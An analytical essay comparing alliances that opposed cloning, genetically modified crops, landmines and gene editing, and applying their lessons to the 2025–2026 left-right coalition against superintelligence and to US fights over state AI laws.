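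In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice. Some Catholic bishops there had opposed genetically modified crops for years, including Dinualdo Gutierrez of Marbel, who campaigned against insect-resistant maize in the early 2000s. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists, took the government to court over Golden Rice and an insect-resistant aubergine. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both, citing a lack of scientific certainty about their safety. Food regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already found the rice safe to eat.

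Opponents argued that children need varied diets, including vegetables that already contain vitamin A, and that Golden Rice could mix with traditional varieties. Supporters replied that poor families often cannot afford such diets, and more than 100 Nobel laureates had asked Greenpeace in 2016 to stop opposing the rice. Children's need for varied diets is a good reason not to rely on Golden Rice alone, but not a reason to forbid it. A stronger objection to the supporters' case is that nobody knows how many families would choose to eat yellow rice, and the court's decision makes it harder to find out.

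### Can an alliance outlast weak evidence?

Many campaigners told the public that modified food might make people ill, but the evidence for this is very weak. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The Academies also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people mostly had not, and found no pattern suggesting harm. A European Commission review of 25 years of EU-funded research had reached a similar conclusion in 2010. Scientists assess crops one at a time, so these findings do not prove that every future crop will be safe.

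The best-known study on the other side came out in September 2012, seven weeks before the vote on Proposition 37. In it, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats that had eaten modified maize. The study used only ten rats of each sex in each group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. The journal retracted it the following year.

Some campaigners changed their minds. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had helped destroy trial crops in the 1990s, publicly apologised in January 2013 and said he had not understood the science. But most organisations did not follow him, and the European restrictions survived for more than a decade after the scientific reviews. One reason is that many members' objections had never depended on the claim that modified crops harm health. An organic grower loses money if modified pollen reaches the crop, even if the pollen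 is harmless. People who object to patents on seeds, or who want to know what they are eating, can also accept the National Academies' findings without changing their position. Heavy use of a single weedkiller on modified crops has also produced resistant weeds, which supports one of the environmentalists' concerns.

Labels and the 2015 opt-outs lasted in Europe partly because they did not require proof that a crop was dangerous. The national emergency bans did, and opponents of the crops could not satisfy the WTO or the EU's own scientists. In California, the campaign for labels had to persuade voters to change the law, and its opponents could point to the weak evidence of health risks and ask why shoppers should pay for a warning about safe food.

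Weak evidence did hurt the opposition in Europe when gene editing arrived. A government that had refused modified maize out of caution, without explaining what was wrong with it, had no settled principle to apply to a plant with no foreign genes. Austria was an exception, arguing that dropping every risk assessment for category 1 plants was incompatible with the precautionary principle and denied consumers a choice, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. Like Austria, Italy had opted out of the maize in 2015, but its agriculture minister, Francesco Lollobrigida, boasted in 2026 that Italy had "led the way" on the new techniques.

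## Which alliance structures lasted?

European opponents of genetically modified crops kept most of their rules even after Italy's largest farming union changed sides. The American labelling campaign split over a federal law. That law is still in force, and a court has since strengthened it.

The table below shows what happened to the alliance and, separately, to the rule in each of eight episodes. It has two rows for the United Nations because different governments backed the narrow treaty and the total ban. The default listed is the one in force when the campaign began.

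| Episode | Demand | Ban or moratorium | Organisation | Older dispute | Opposing beneficiaries | Default | Groups kept cooperating | Kept the same demand | Rule adopted | Rule lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, US Congress, 2001–07 | Package | Ban; the left wanted a moratorium on research | Loose | Abortion | Strong | Allowed | Partly | No | No | No rule |
| Cloning, UN, narrow text, 2001–05 | Narrow | Ban | Loose | Abortion, indirectly | Weak | Allowed | Partly | No | No | No rule |
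| Cloning, UN, total ban, 2002–05 | Package | Ban | Loose | Abortion | Strong | Allowed | Yes | Until late 2004 | Declaration only | Never binding |
| Germline resolution, 1983 | Package | Ban | One broker | Slight | Weak | Allowed | Briefly | No | No | No rule |
| Gene-editing rider, from 2015 | Narrow | Renewed with each budget | None | Slight | Weak until 2025 | Allowed after FDA review | Hard to tell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
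| Landmines, from 1992 | Narrow | Ban | Loose but closely coordinated | Slight | Strong in some states | Allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Modified crops, Europe, from 1996 | Package | Moratorium, then permanent rules | Loose | None | Moderate | Forbidden until approved | Until about 2021 | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Crop labels, US, from 2012 | Narrow | Neither; a labelling rule | Loose | None | Strong | No label | Until 2016 | No | Weaker version | Yes |

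Readers may reasonably disagree with some of these entries, including those in the last row. The demand counts as narrow because every member of the campaign wanted labels. But one could call it a package, because the campaign groups wanted words that any shopper could read, while organic companies also wanted to protect their own "non-GMO" claims. The organisation was loose because separate committees ran the state ballots, although a few organic businesses paid for much of the work. The opposing beneficiaries were clearly strong, and outspent the campaign by about five to one in California. The default was food without labels, except in Vermont for a few weeks in 2016.

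The outcomes are harder to code. The campaign split in 2016, but a grocery chain and the Center for Food Safety went to court together four years later, which might count as partial cooperation. Many campaigners saw the "weaker version" as a defeat. Changing "narrow" to "package" and "weaker version" to "no" would make the row much like the one for cloning in Congress. Narrow demands would then have a slightly weaker record, with two rules won in three attempts instead of three in four.

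As coded here, three of the four rules that governments adopted came from narrow demands. Whether a campaign was caught up in an older dispute is a slightly better guide to its outcome, because none of the three campaigns caught up in the abortion dispute won a binding rule. But all three concerned cloning and took place in the same few years, with the same American president pressing for the same ban.

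### Two texts at the United Nations

Sabatier's framework implies that a package demand should lose supporters sooner than a narrow one. The UN votes on cloning are a good test because the UN published each draft's sponsors and how every country voted.

On 6 November 2003, the legal committee voted to postpone the subject by a margin of one. All 14 sponsors of Belgium's narrower draft voted for the delay, giving up a vote on their own text to prevent one on Costa Rica's total ban. None of the total ban's 45 sponsors voted for the delay or abstained. In the vote on the final declaration 16 months later, 36 of those 45 voted yes, eight were absent, and Spain, which had since changed its government, voted no. Belgium's 14 sponsors split slightly more, with 11 voting no, Liechtenstein and Switzerland voting yes, and South Africa abstaining.

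So the alliance with the wider demand held together at least as well as its rival, which counts against Sabatier. Sunstein's account fits better, because Uganda and Ethiopia could support the same sentence for different reasons without settling which reason was right. However, the 45 had already chosen to sponsor the total ban, and the United States was lobbying hard to keep them. Governments can also instruct their delegates, a form of control that doesn't exist over individuals such as Howard Zinn.

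Neither side got a cloning treaty. Aschwanden's *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* reports that in December 2003 the United States and Costa Rica tried to force a vote in the full UN Assembly, then proposed a shorter delay instead, apparently because they had counted their votes and did not have enough. Baumgartner and colleagues would expect this outcome when people who want change disagree about which change to make.

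### Crops on two continents

The European and American crop campaigns used similar arguments against the same companies, but the Europeans won far more. That may be because the default favoured them. But the two places also differed in how many farmers already grew the crops and how much people trusted food regulators, so the comparison can't show how much the default mattered.

A comparison within Europe isolates the effect of voting rules a little better. Many of the same kinds of groups opposed genetically modified crops in 1999 and the gene-editing law in 2026, but a minority of governments could block approvals in 1999, while opponents needed a majority in 2026. The technology had also changed, so even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rules.

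The crop cases suggest that Yandle's theory is half right. The American law of 2016, which food companies and organic businesses both accepted, has lasted a decade. But Europe's much stricter rules have lasted longer, and the supermarkets that supported them mostly wanted to avoid annoying their customers. Commercial backing may help a rule last, but it isn't necessary, and it seems to be bad for the alliance. The Organic Trade Association settled for a law the campaign groups hated, and Coldiretti changed its mind once gene editing offered its members something useful.

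European governments split over gene editing much as Rawls's account predicts for people who share a rule but no principle. Austria, which had a general argument about precaution, voted no, while Italy voted yes. The organic farmers also kept their position, though they had a commercial reason as well as a principle. This is the best evidence for Rawls in any of the episodes. It is also compatible with Sunstein's account, because the shallow agreement lasted two decades while the technology stayed the same.

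### Mines near Russia and far from it

The landmine treaty provides the most useful comparison. Its members accepted the same rule, and the same campaign lobbied them, but the five countries that left all border Russia, while members elsewhere have stayed. The alliance's structure was the same for every member, so it cannot explain why only some left.

The treaty exits are evidence against any theory that expects a well-organised alliance to protect its rule. They also limit what the default can explain, since leaving a treaty is easier than changing the national policies that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. The exits fit well with Yandle's remark that outside changes usually undo lasting rules, although he was thinking of technology and prices, not an invasion.

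The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a partial check on whether Russia's membership might have prevented the five withdrawals, because Russia, the United States and China all belong to it. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), 191 states have joined, more than have ratified any other arms limitation agreement. North Korea nevertheless announced its withdrawal in 2003, citing "extraordinary events" that threatened its interests, though not all countries have recognised the withdrawal. A government that feels threatened may therefore leave even a treaty that includes the great powers. Still, one disputed withdrawal in more than half a century is a better record than five in three months.

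### Closeness and brokers

Whittier's work implies that adversaries can cooperate only at a distance, while Levi and Murphy's findings suggest that partners last longer if they build something together. Each seems to be right about different people. The landmine campaign's members met constantly and trusted one another, but few of them needed to protect a reputation for fighting each other. In the cloning dispute, closeness did harm, because some progressives hurried to distance themselves once National Right to Life advertised its support from environmentalists. Whittier's other prediction, that the stronger partner gets its version of the rule, also holds up fairly well. Congress debated the abortion opponents' permanent ban rather than the moratorium the left preferred, and the organic companies had more say over the federal label than the campaign groups did.

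If adversaries have to stay apart, someone else must carry messages between them. Jeremy Rifkin did this for the germline resolution of 1983, the appeal against gene patents in 1995 and the progressives' statement on cloning in 2002. He was very good at getting signatures, but signing created no ties between the signers. When reporters called them in 1983 and 2002, several had different ideas of what they had endorsed, and the signers had no regular meeting where they could sort this out.

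The landmine campaign also owed a great deal to one organiser, Jody Williams, but its members worked directly with each other, and it survived her quarrel with Bobby Muller. The contrast with Rifkin's alliances suggests that an alliance is fragile when it depends on a single broker. But Rifkin's alliances may have been fragile because he tended to take up issues years before there was anything to ban, when even a well-run campaign might have struggled to keep its members' attention. And without him, Jerry Falwell and Jim Wallis would probably not have signed the same document.

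A broker can also get a text adopted without getting the two sides to agree, as Italy did with the UN declaration on cloning.

### Eight rows are not eight experiments

One problem with the table, as Rifkin's career suggests, is that the same people and groups appear in more than one case. Andrew Kimbrell opposed research cloning and then led one of the main groups in the labelling fight. Friends of the Earth campaigned on both cloning and crops. Dave Weldon sponsored both the House cloning ban and the rider against patents on embryos.

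The episodes share causes too. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, counts the birth of Dolly the sheep among the events that turned Europeans against modified crops, although the two were scientifically unrelated. Dolly also started the cloning debate. If her birth helped set off several of the campaigns, they are not independent evidence about how campaigns work. The eight rows probably amount to about four separate observations, fewer than the number of columns that might explain them, so anyone who looks long enough will find a column that fits.

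The cases in the table are also famous. People who considered a technology and quietly dropped it left little for historians to study, and alliances that fell apart before going public left even less. The table therefore contains too many public fights and may miss the easiest successes and the earliest failures.

### Was the technology worth having?

Restrictions may last because few people want the technology, in which case the alliances behind them hardly matter. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, pointed out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world needs no agreement to avoid building useless machines. But she also listed technologies that she guessed were valuable and that people had nevertheless slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to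 the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list also includes modified food, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She found the last of these especially notable because countries have mostly avoided it without any explicit agreement.

Grace concluded that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. A later report from the same group tested this on three cases where enormous sums were at stake: nuclear power, experiments to cool the planet, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Reflecting some sunlight back into space could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost perhaps a thousandth as much. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives one main reason to doubt that such cases show people resisting financial temptation. It is often unclear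 who could have collected the money, as with cooler weather, which a company can't charge the world for.

This objection applies strongly to human reproduction. Nobody has shown that a company could make much money from cloned babies, and until 2025 hardly anyone was trying to sell edited ones. The objection also fits the other episodes. Patients and universities badly wanted research cloning, and Congress never banned it. Finland wanted mines again once Russia looked dangerous, and farmers took more interest in gene editing after droughts. Overall, the strength of a technology's supporters predicts the outcomes about as well as any feature of the alliance against it.

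Usefulness doesn't explain two of the episodes. Farmers in much of the world chose to grow modified crops, yet most of Europe has kept them out of its fields for a generation. More than 150 governments gave up anti-personnel landmines, a cheap weapon that many of their own officers thought useful. Usefulness also explains what people do with a technology better than it explains the law. Almost nobody powerful wanted cloned babies, but what opponents demanded of each other kept both Congress and the UN from prohibiting them.

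Independent research cannot yet settle the question. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a catalogue of possible cases of restraint, lists human genetic engineering, modified crops and landmines only among the cases its researchers have not investigated.

### What studies of protest add

Harrison estimated the effect of protest in each case by guessing how likely the outcome was with and without the protests, then taking the difference. He put it at 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops, the case he was most confident about, and at 10 to 30 for Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations. He chose cases whose commercial and strategic motives resembled those behind AI, and argued that electricity and the printing press were poor comparisons because large companies did not race to develop them.

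These are Harrison's judgements alone, and he researched most cases for only two to four hours. He also disclosed that he had taken part in protests against AI. A bigger problem is that he looked for cases in which protest might have worked. His sample can therefore show that protesters sometimes influence a powerful industry, but not how often they fail or whether the failed protests had equally broad alliances.

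Two of Harrison's cases bear on whether broader alliances have more influence. In one, environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, wrote to oppose a balloon test by Harvard scientists who were studying ways to dim sunlight. The test would not have released particles. About a month after the letter, the project's advisory committee put the test on hold. In the other case, more than 50 organisations signed a letter against a similar British project. The scientists had already postponed it, and when it was cancelled their leader blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. Harrison gives the Saami letter 30 to 60 points of influence and the letter with more signatories only 10 to 30. These two cases don't show that diverse movements are more likely to succeed, though Harrison believes they are and cites other research to support this.

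Researchers in AI governance have recently been wary of historical precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those who draw these lessons acknowledge that nobody can check what a different policy would have done. Hatz thinks the comparisons are still useful as warnings, because a policy that failed under easier conditions is doubtful under harder ones. One of the 43 works is by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who has studied why states give up technologies. He and others look to norms, openness and communities of experts when inspectors can't reliably verify compliance. The landmine campaign offers some support for this approach, because its own researchers monitor a treaty with weak verification.

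Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want an international system able to halt the training of dangerous AI, examined four precedents and found that none governs computing power the way they propose. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that the fit is poor because a country that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint requires each country to verify what the others are doing. Of the eight episodes, only the landmine treaty faced a similar problem, and it failed first in the places where that problem was most severe.

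### What survives

Six generalisations seem worth keeping.

- A restriction that is already the default can outlive quarrels among its supporters. This deserves high confidence within a legislature, because Europe's crop rules and the American gene-editing rider agree with a much larger study of lobbying. It deserves much less for treaties that members can leave by giving notice.
- A restriction is in most danger when somebody powerful comes to want the technology more. Confidence is fairly high, since the landmine exits show the effect with the alliance held constant.
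- Breadth alone rarely wins a new rule. Confidence is fairly high. The 45 sponsors at the UN and the odd couples in Congress both failed, and Baumgartner and colleagues found at most a weak effect of numbers across 98 issues.
- Alliances tend to split when someone offers part of what they want and only some members can accept it. The moratorium on research cloning, the scannable food label and the exemption for gene-edited plants all had this effect, while the landmine campaign refused every exception and stayed together. Confidence is moderate, because the pattern came from these cases and nobody has tested it on others.
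- Commercial partners strengthen a rule but are usually the first to accept a weaker one. Confidence is moderate to low, as the evidence is almost entirely about food.
- Narrow demands and multiple brokers help an alliance to last. Both ideas are plausible, but confidence is low. The UN votes contradict the first, and the second rests largely on comparing Jeremy Rifkin with the landmine campaign.

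## Who opposes superintelligence together, and what have they agreed on?

Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, have signed the same two texts on superintelligence. The first, from October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition. The second, from March 2026, contains 33 principles on subjects from off-switches to family life. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, organised both. In November 2026 another group organised a third text, against the AI company Anthropic. Some of the people who signed it want AI to advance as fast as possible.

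### One sentence with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the project must have "strong public buy-in". According to its introduction, the statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each of them knows the others object too.

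The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), a launch press release that the institute later reposted, also names Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

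### A ban or a moratorium?

Even sympathetic readers describe the Statement in different ways. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* uses the word "ban", while the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, used "moratorium". Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

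Because the Statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, "moratorium" is the more accurate word. But the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a signer could still want to keep the prohibition even if scientists agreed and the public approved. The text also doesn't specify who would judge whether there was a consensus, or whether public buy-in means a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. Anyone who expects the conditions never to be met can treat the prohibition as a permanent ban.

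The signers' comments cover this range. Bengio talked about what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Moore called creating such machines "immoral" and "completely unnecessary", objections that no proof of safety would answer. Both men can support the same sentence for now, as Sunstein would have advised, but they might disagree if a laboratory convinced most scientists that it had solved the safety problem. The progressives' 2002 letter on cloning was similarly open-ended.

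The definition of superintelligence varies too. The Statement's introduction describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the press release describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most" of them. A company's AI could meet the second definition well before the first, so anyone drafting a law would have to choose between them.

### The New Orleans meeting

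FLI then brought possible allies together in person. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a report for The Verge, Nguyen (2026) writes that about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and that none knew who else was coming until they walked in. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the conference website, the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives 26 to 28 January 2026.

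Nguyen reports that the organisers kept the guest list private, but the website names about 100 people, a dozen of them FLI staff. Those named include two employees of the conservative Heritage Foundation, an official of the American Civil Liberties Union, a programme director at the feminist Women's Media Center, and the person in charge of AI governance for the Mormon church. The website also names Katja Grace, who compiled the list of technologies that people had chosen to slow down.

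No AI company was invited. FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, had produced 23 principles for AI research, whose endorsers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Emilia Javorsky, who runs FLI's futures programme, told Nguyen that leaving companies out this time was deliberate, because she had seen their interests come to dominate such meetings.

Joe Allen, a guest and former correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*, was surprised by how quickly the group agreed on points such as refusing legal personhood to AI. Every point had the support of at least 94% of those present. But FLI had chosen the guests and written the preamble, which was published unchanged.

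### Thirty-three principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March, groups its principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty, and holding companies accountable. The principles would require labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work, safety tests for chatbots before release, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. They also oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts of AI companies, and AI that replaces family, friends or congregations.

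The early endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). By December 2026 more than 900 people and 313 organisations had signed. The signatories included Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, although the authors had excluded the AI industry from their discussions. He recently told an interviewer that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Aligning an AI means making it reliably do what people intend.

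Organised labour's support was more qualified than it first looked. FLI told The Verge that the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, had signed, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The Tech Institute published its own statement alongside the Declaration. The statement supported "the spirit" of the principles, rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and added demands including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. FLI's error seems to have done less harm than National Right to Life's similar one about Friends of the Earth, perhaps because the Tech Institute agreed with most of the text.

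Only one of the Declaration's 33 principles concerns superintelligence directly, and it repeats the 2025 Statement with small changes. The Statement asks for a consensus that development "will be done" safely, while the Declaration asks only for a consensus that it "can be done" safely. If scientists agreed that a careful team could build superintelligence safely, but didn't trust any existing company to do so, that would meet the Declaration's condition but not the Statement's. The Declaration also says "until" where the Statement has "not lifted before", which makes it read more like a moratorium. The drafters may not have meant anything by these changes, but differences this small can matter, as they did when the UN's negotiators argued for months over whether to write human "being" or human "life".

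### Should the alliance ask for anything else?

The Declaration is a package of demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two prominent opponents of superintelligence who think it would probably kill everyone, argue against such packages in *Keep the Coalition Large*. They were responding to people who also wanted to oppose AI art or robotic weapons, to make the message a simpler "anti-AI" one.

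Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if superintelligence could end humanity, everyone who wants humanity to survive has a reason to help stop it, whatever they think of AI in schools or self-driving cars. They say that each added issue excludes the people who disagree about it, and that an alliance that requires agreement on a long list of questions will not survive. They compare the problem to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union considered each other a terrible threat but treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger. That allowed the two countries to set up a hotline and cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares encourage people to work on other AI issues separately.

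The case for a package is partly that it covers what most people care about. The Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A teachers' union answers to its members and can more easily justify spending their money on a text that also protects children. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union might have pushed for child safety on its own, but that legislators would feel more pressure from several unions acting with religious groups and people from the other party. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress goes further, writing in his biography for the New Orleans meeting that his organisation considers everyone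 worried about AI to be on the same side, whatever their reasons.

The package does not seem to have driven many people away so far. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio, Moore and Kim all signed both texts, and Soares is on the list for New Orleans. But endorsing 33 principles is much easier than campaigning for a bill that contains them. A conservative may accept the words "shared prosperity" and still oppose any tax meant to produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning therefore applies more to campaigning for a bill than to gathering endorsements. Their own approach has a weakness when gathering endorsements, since a group that ranks superintelligence last among its worries has little reason to join a campaign about superintelligence alone.

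The package also gives legislators an easy way to satisfy some of the alliance. They could require labels and protect children, as many voters want, without restricting superintelligence. But people who reject the package can still sign the shorter Statement, so FLI has not forced anyone to choose between the two.

### What the polls asked

FLI published a poll with each text. In the October 2025 poll, 30% of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said that developers should wait until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted unregulated development. FLI added the first two groups to report that 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people who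 weren't sure.

The second poll asked 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 to choose between pairs of opposing statements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). In one pair, 80% chose human control with strong oversight, 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI, and 10% were unsure. On superintelligence, 69% wanted it prohibited until proven safe. Forced choices exaggerate agreement, because someone who wants moderate rules and fairly quick progress has to pick the nearer statement, which will probably be the one about human control.

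Later polls, some from organisations with no stake in the campaign, found similar worries but less support for stopping.

- Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
- 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A computer scientist at the university noted that people worried much more about humans using AI to hurt others.
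- Eight in ten adults wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported for the polling centre AP-NORC. The same share wanted it to protect workers. In this poll 64% thought that AI was developing too fast, and few trusted either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).
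- Just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports the highest recent support for an actual ban. The bill, by Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans would accept a moratorium with conditions, while perhaps a third want a permanent ban. They give little evidence of how many people would change their vote over the issue.

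### A statement against one company

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced another unusual list of names on 18 November, the day before Anthropic, the developer of Claude, first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning about it, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the organisers pointed in particular to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

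Tegmark, Soares and Allen signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who, under the name Beff Jezos, founded a movement for faster AI development. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything".

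Verdon and Soares disagree about superintelligence too. Verdon worries that Anthropic will use regulation to hold back its competitors, whereas Soares wants every company to stop. Dellinger (2026) argues in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that the organisers kept the text vague enough for almost anyone to sign. The text asks readers to "reject" Anthropic's pursuit of power but proposes no law, so its signers have agreed to oppose the company but not to support any restriction on the technology. If Congress proposed to license AI developers, Verdon and Soares would probably take opposite sides.

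Some still found the text too strong. Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly available AI models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but declined to sign because of the tone. Hendrycks said numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed but feared losing funding or damaging relationships. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but the risk it describes resembles the one Whittier found among feminists and conservatives, except that the AI safety groups feared upsetting a company and its friends rather than their own members.

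### Brokers and money

Tegmark has been the alliance's main broker. He invited Allen to New Orleans and to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union had spent a lot of time talking to him over several months. FLI also employs a moral theologian to work with religious groups and an organiser to work with unions, so its allies have someone to contact between statements.

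FLI also pays for much of the public campaigning. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina with a budget of up to $8 million. Transformer, a news outlet that covers the subject, disclosed that FLI was a donor to its publisher.

The alliance now also has a more formal body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 member organisations and a chief executive. Its steering committee includes FLI, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded. The coalition's executive director, Lara Galinsky, was on the New Orleans list as an employee of Project Liberty. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages, help design safer AI systems and work with countries other than the United States and China. Its five areas of work do not include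 prohibiting superintelligence, the alliance's most ambitious demand.

Opponents say this money discredits the movement, which some of them call a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, concedes that many well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI, but argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on them. Johnston later signed the statement on Anthropic, so he is not neutral. Both sides have rich backers, but that is not evidence of who is right about the risk.

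### Is it more than a list of names?

Dellinger calls the statements that Hendrycks organises "very agreeable and ultimately meaningless". The best evidence for this is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both signed it, and their companies went on building more powerful systems.

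The organisers reply that a movement has to begin somewhere. Weingarten told Nguyen that people must force the government to act, and that "you start with a statement of principles". A public list can also reassure people who have kept quiet for fear of being alone, which was the declared aim of the 2025 Statement. Allen signed but was more doubtful about what organisers can do. He told the New Orleans meeting that people could inspire a pro-human movement but not engineer one.

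The alliance has done more than Jeremy Rifkin's signers did. Its members met for several days before publishing the Declaration, and some now campaign for it with their own arguments. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Ekō asks people to sign the same text to stop billionaires from treating the world as a laboratory. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies supports it as a way to oppose what he calls a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families. Members of the landmine campaign also made their own arguments, but they all wanted the same ban.

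Signing, advertising and sharing an office are different from lobbying or voting for the same bill. As a charity, FLI cannot campaign for candidates, and most signers do not sit in a legislature. Fights over state laws and elections are a harder test of whether the allies will act together. Neither the Statement nor the Declaration sets out how they would decide whether to accept a bill that enacted most of the 33 principles but left out the one on superintelligence.

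## Will left and right stay together against superintelligence?

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. The House version of President Trump's main tax and spending bill would have frozen enforcement for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and musicians' voices. Child-safety groups and conservative activists, including Steve Bannon, kept objecting, so she gave up the compromise, and she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the freeze.

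The vote makes the agreement look wider than it was. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the freeze, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. By November Republicans were trying again, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Still, people on the left and right had worked together to remove the freeze and succeeded.

They have also proposed laws together. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems for government testing before release. A year later Bannon and Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, according to Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*

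### Refusing a federal override

After Congress refused to override state AI laws, Trump tried to weaken them without legislation. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, has disputed the government's authority at each step.

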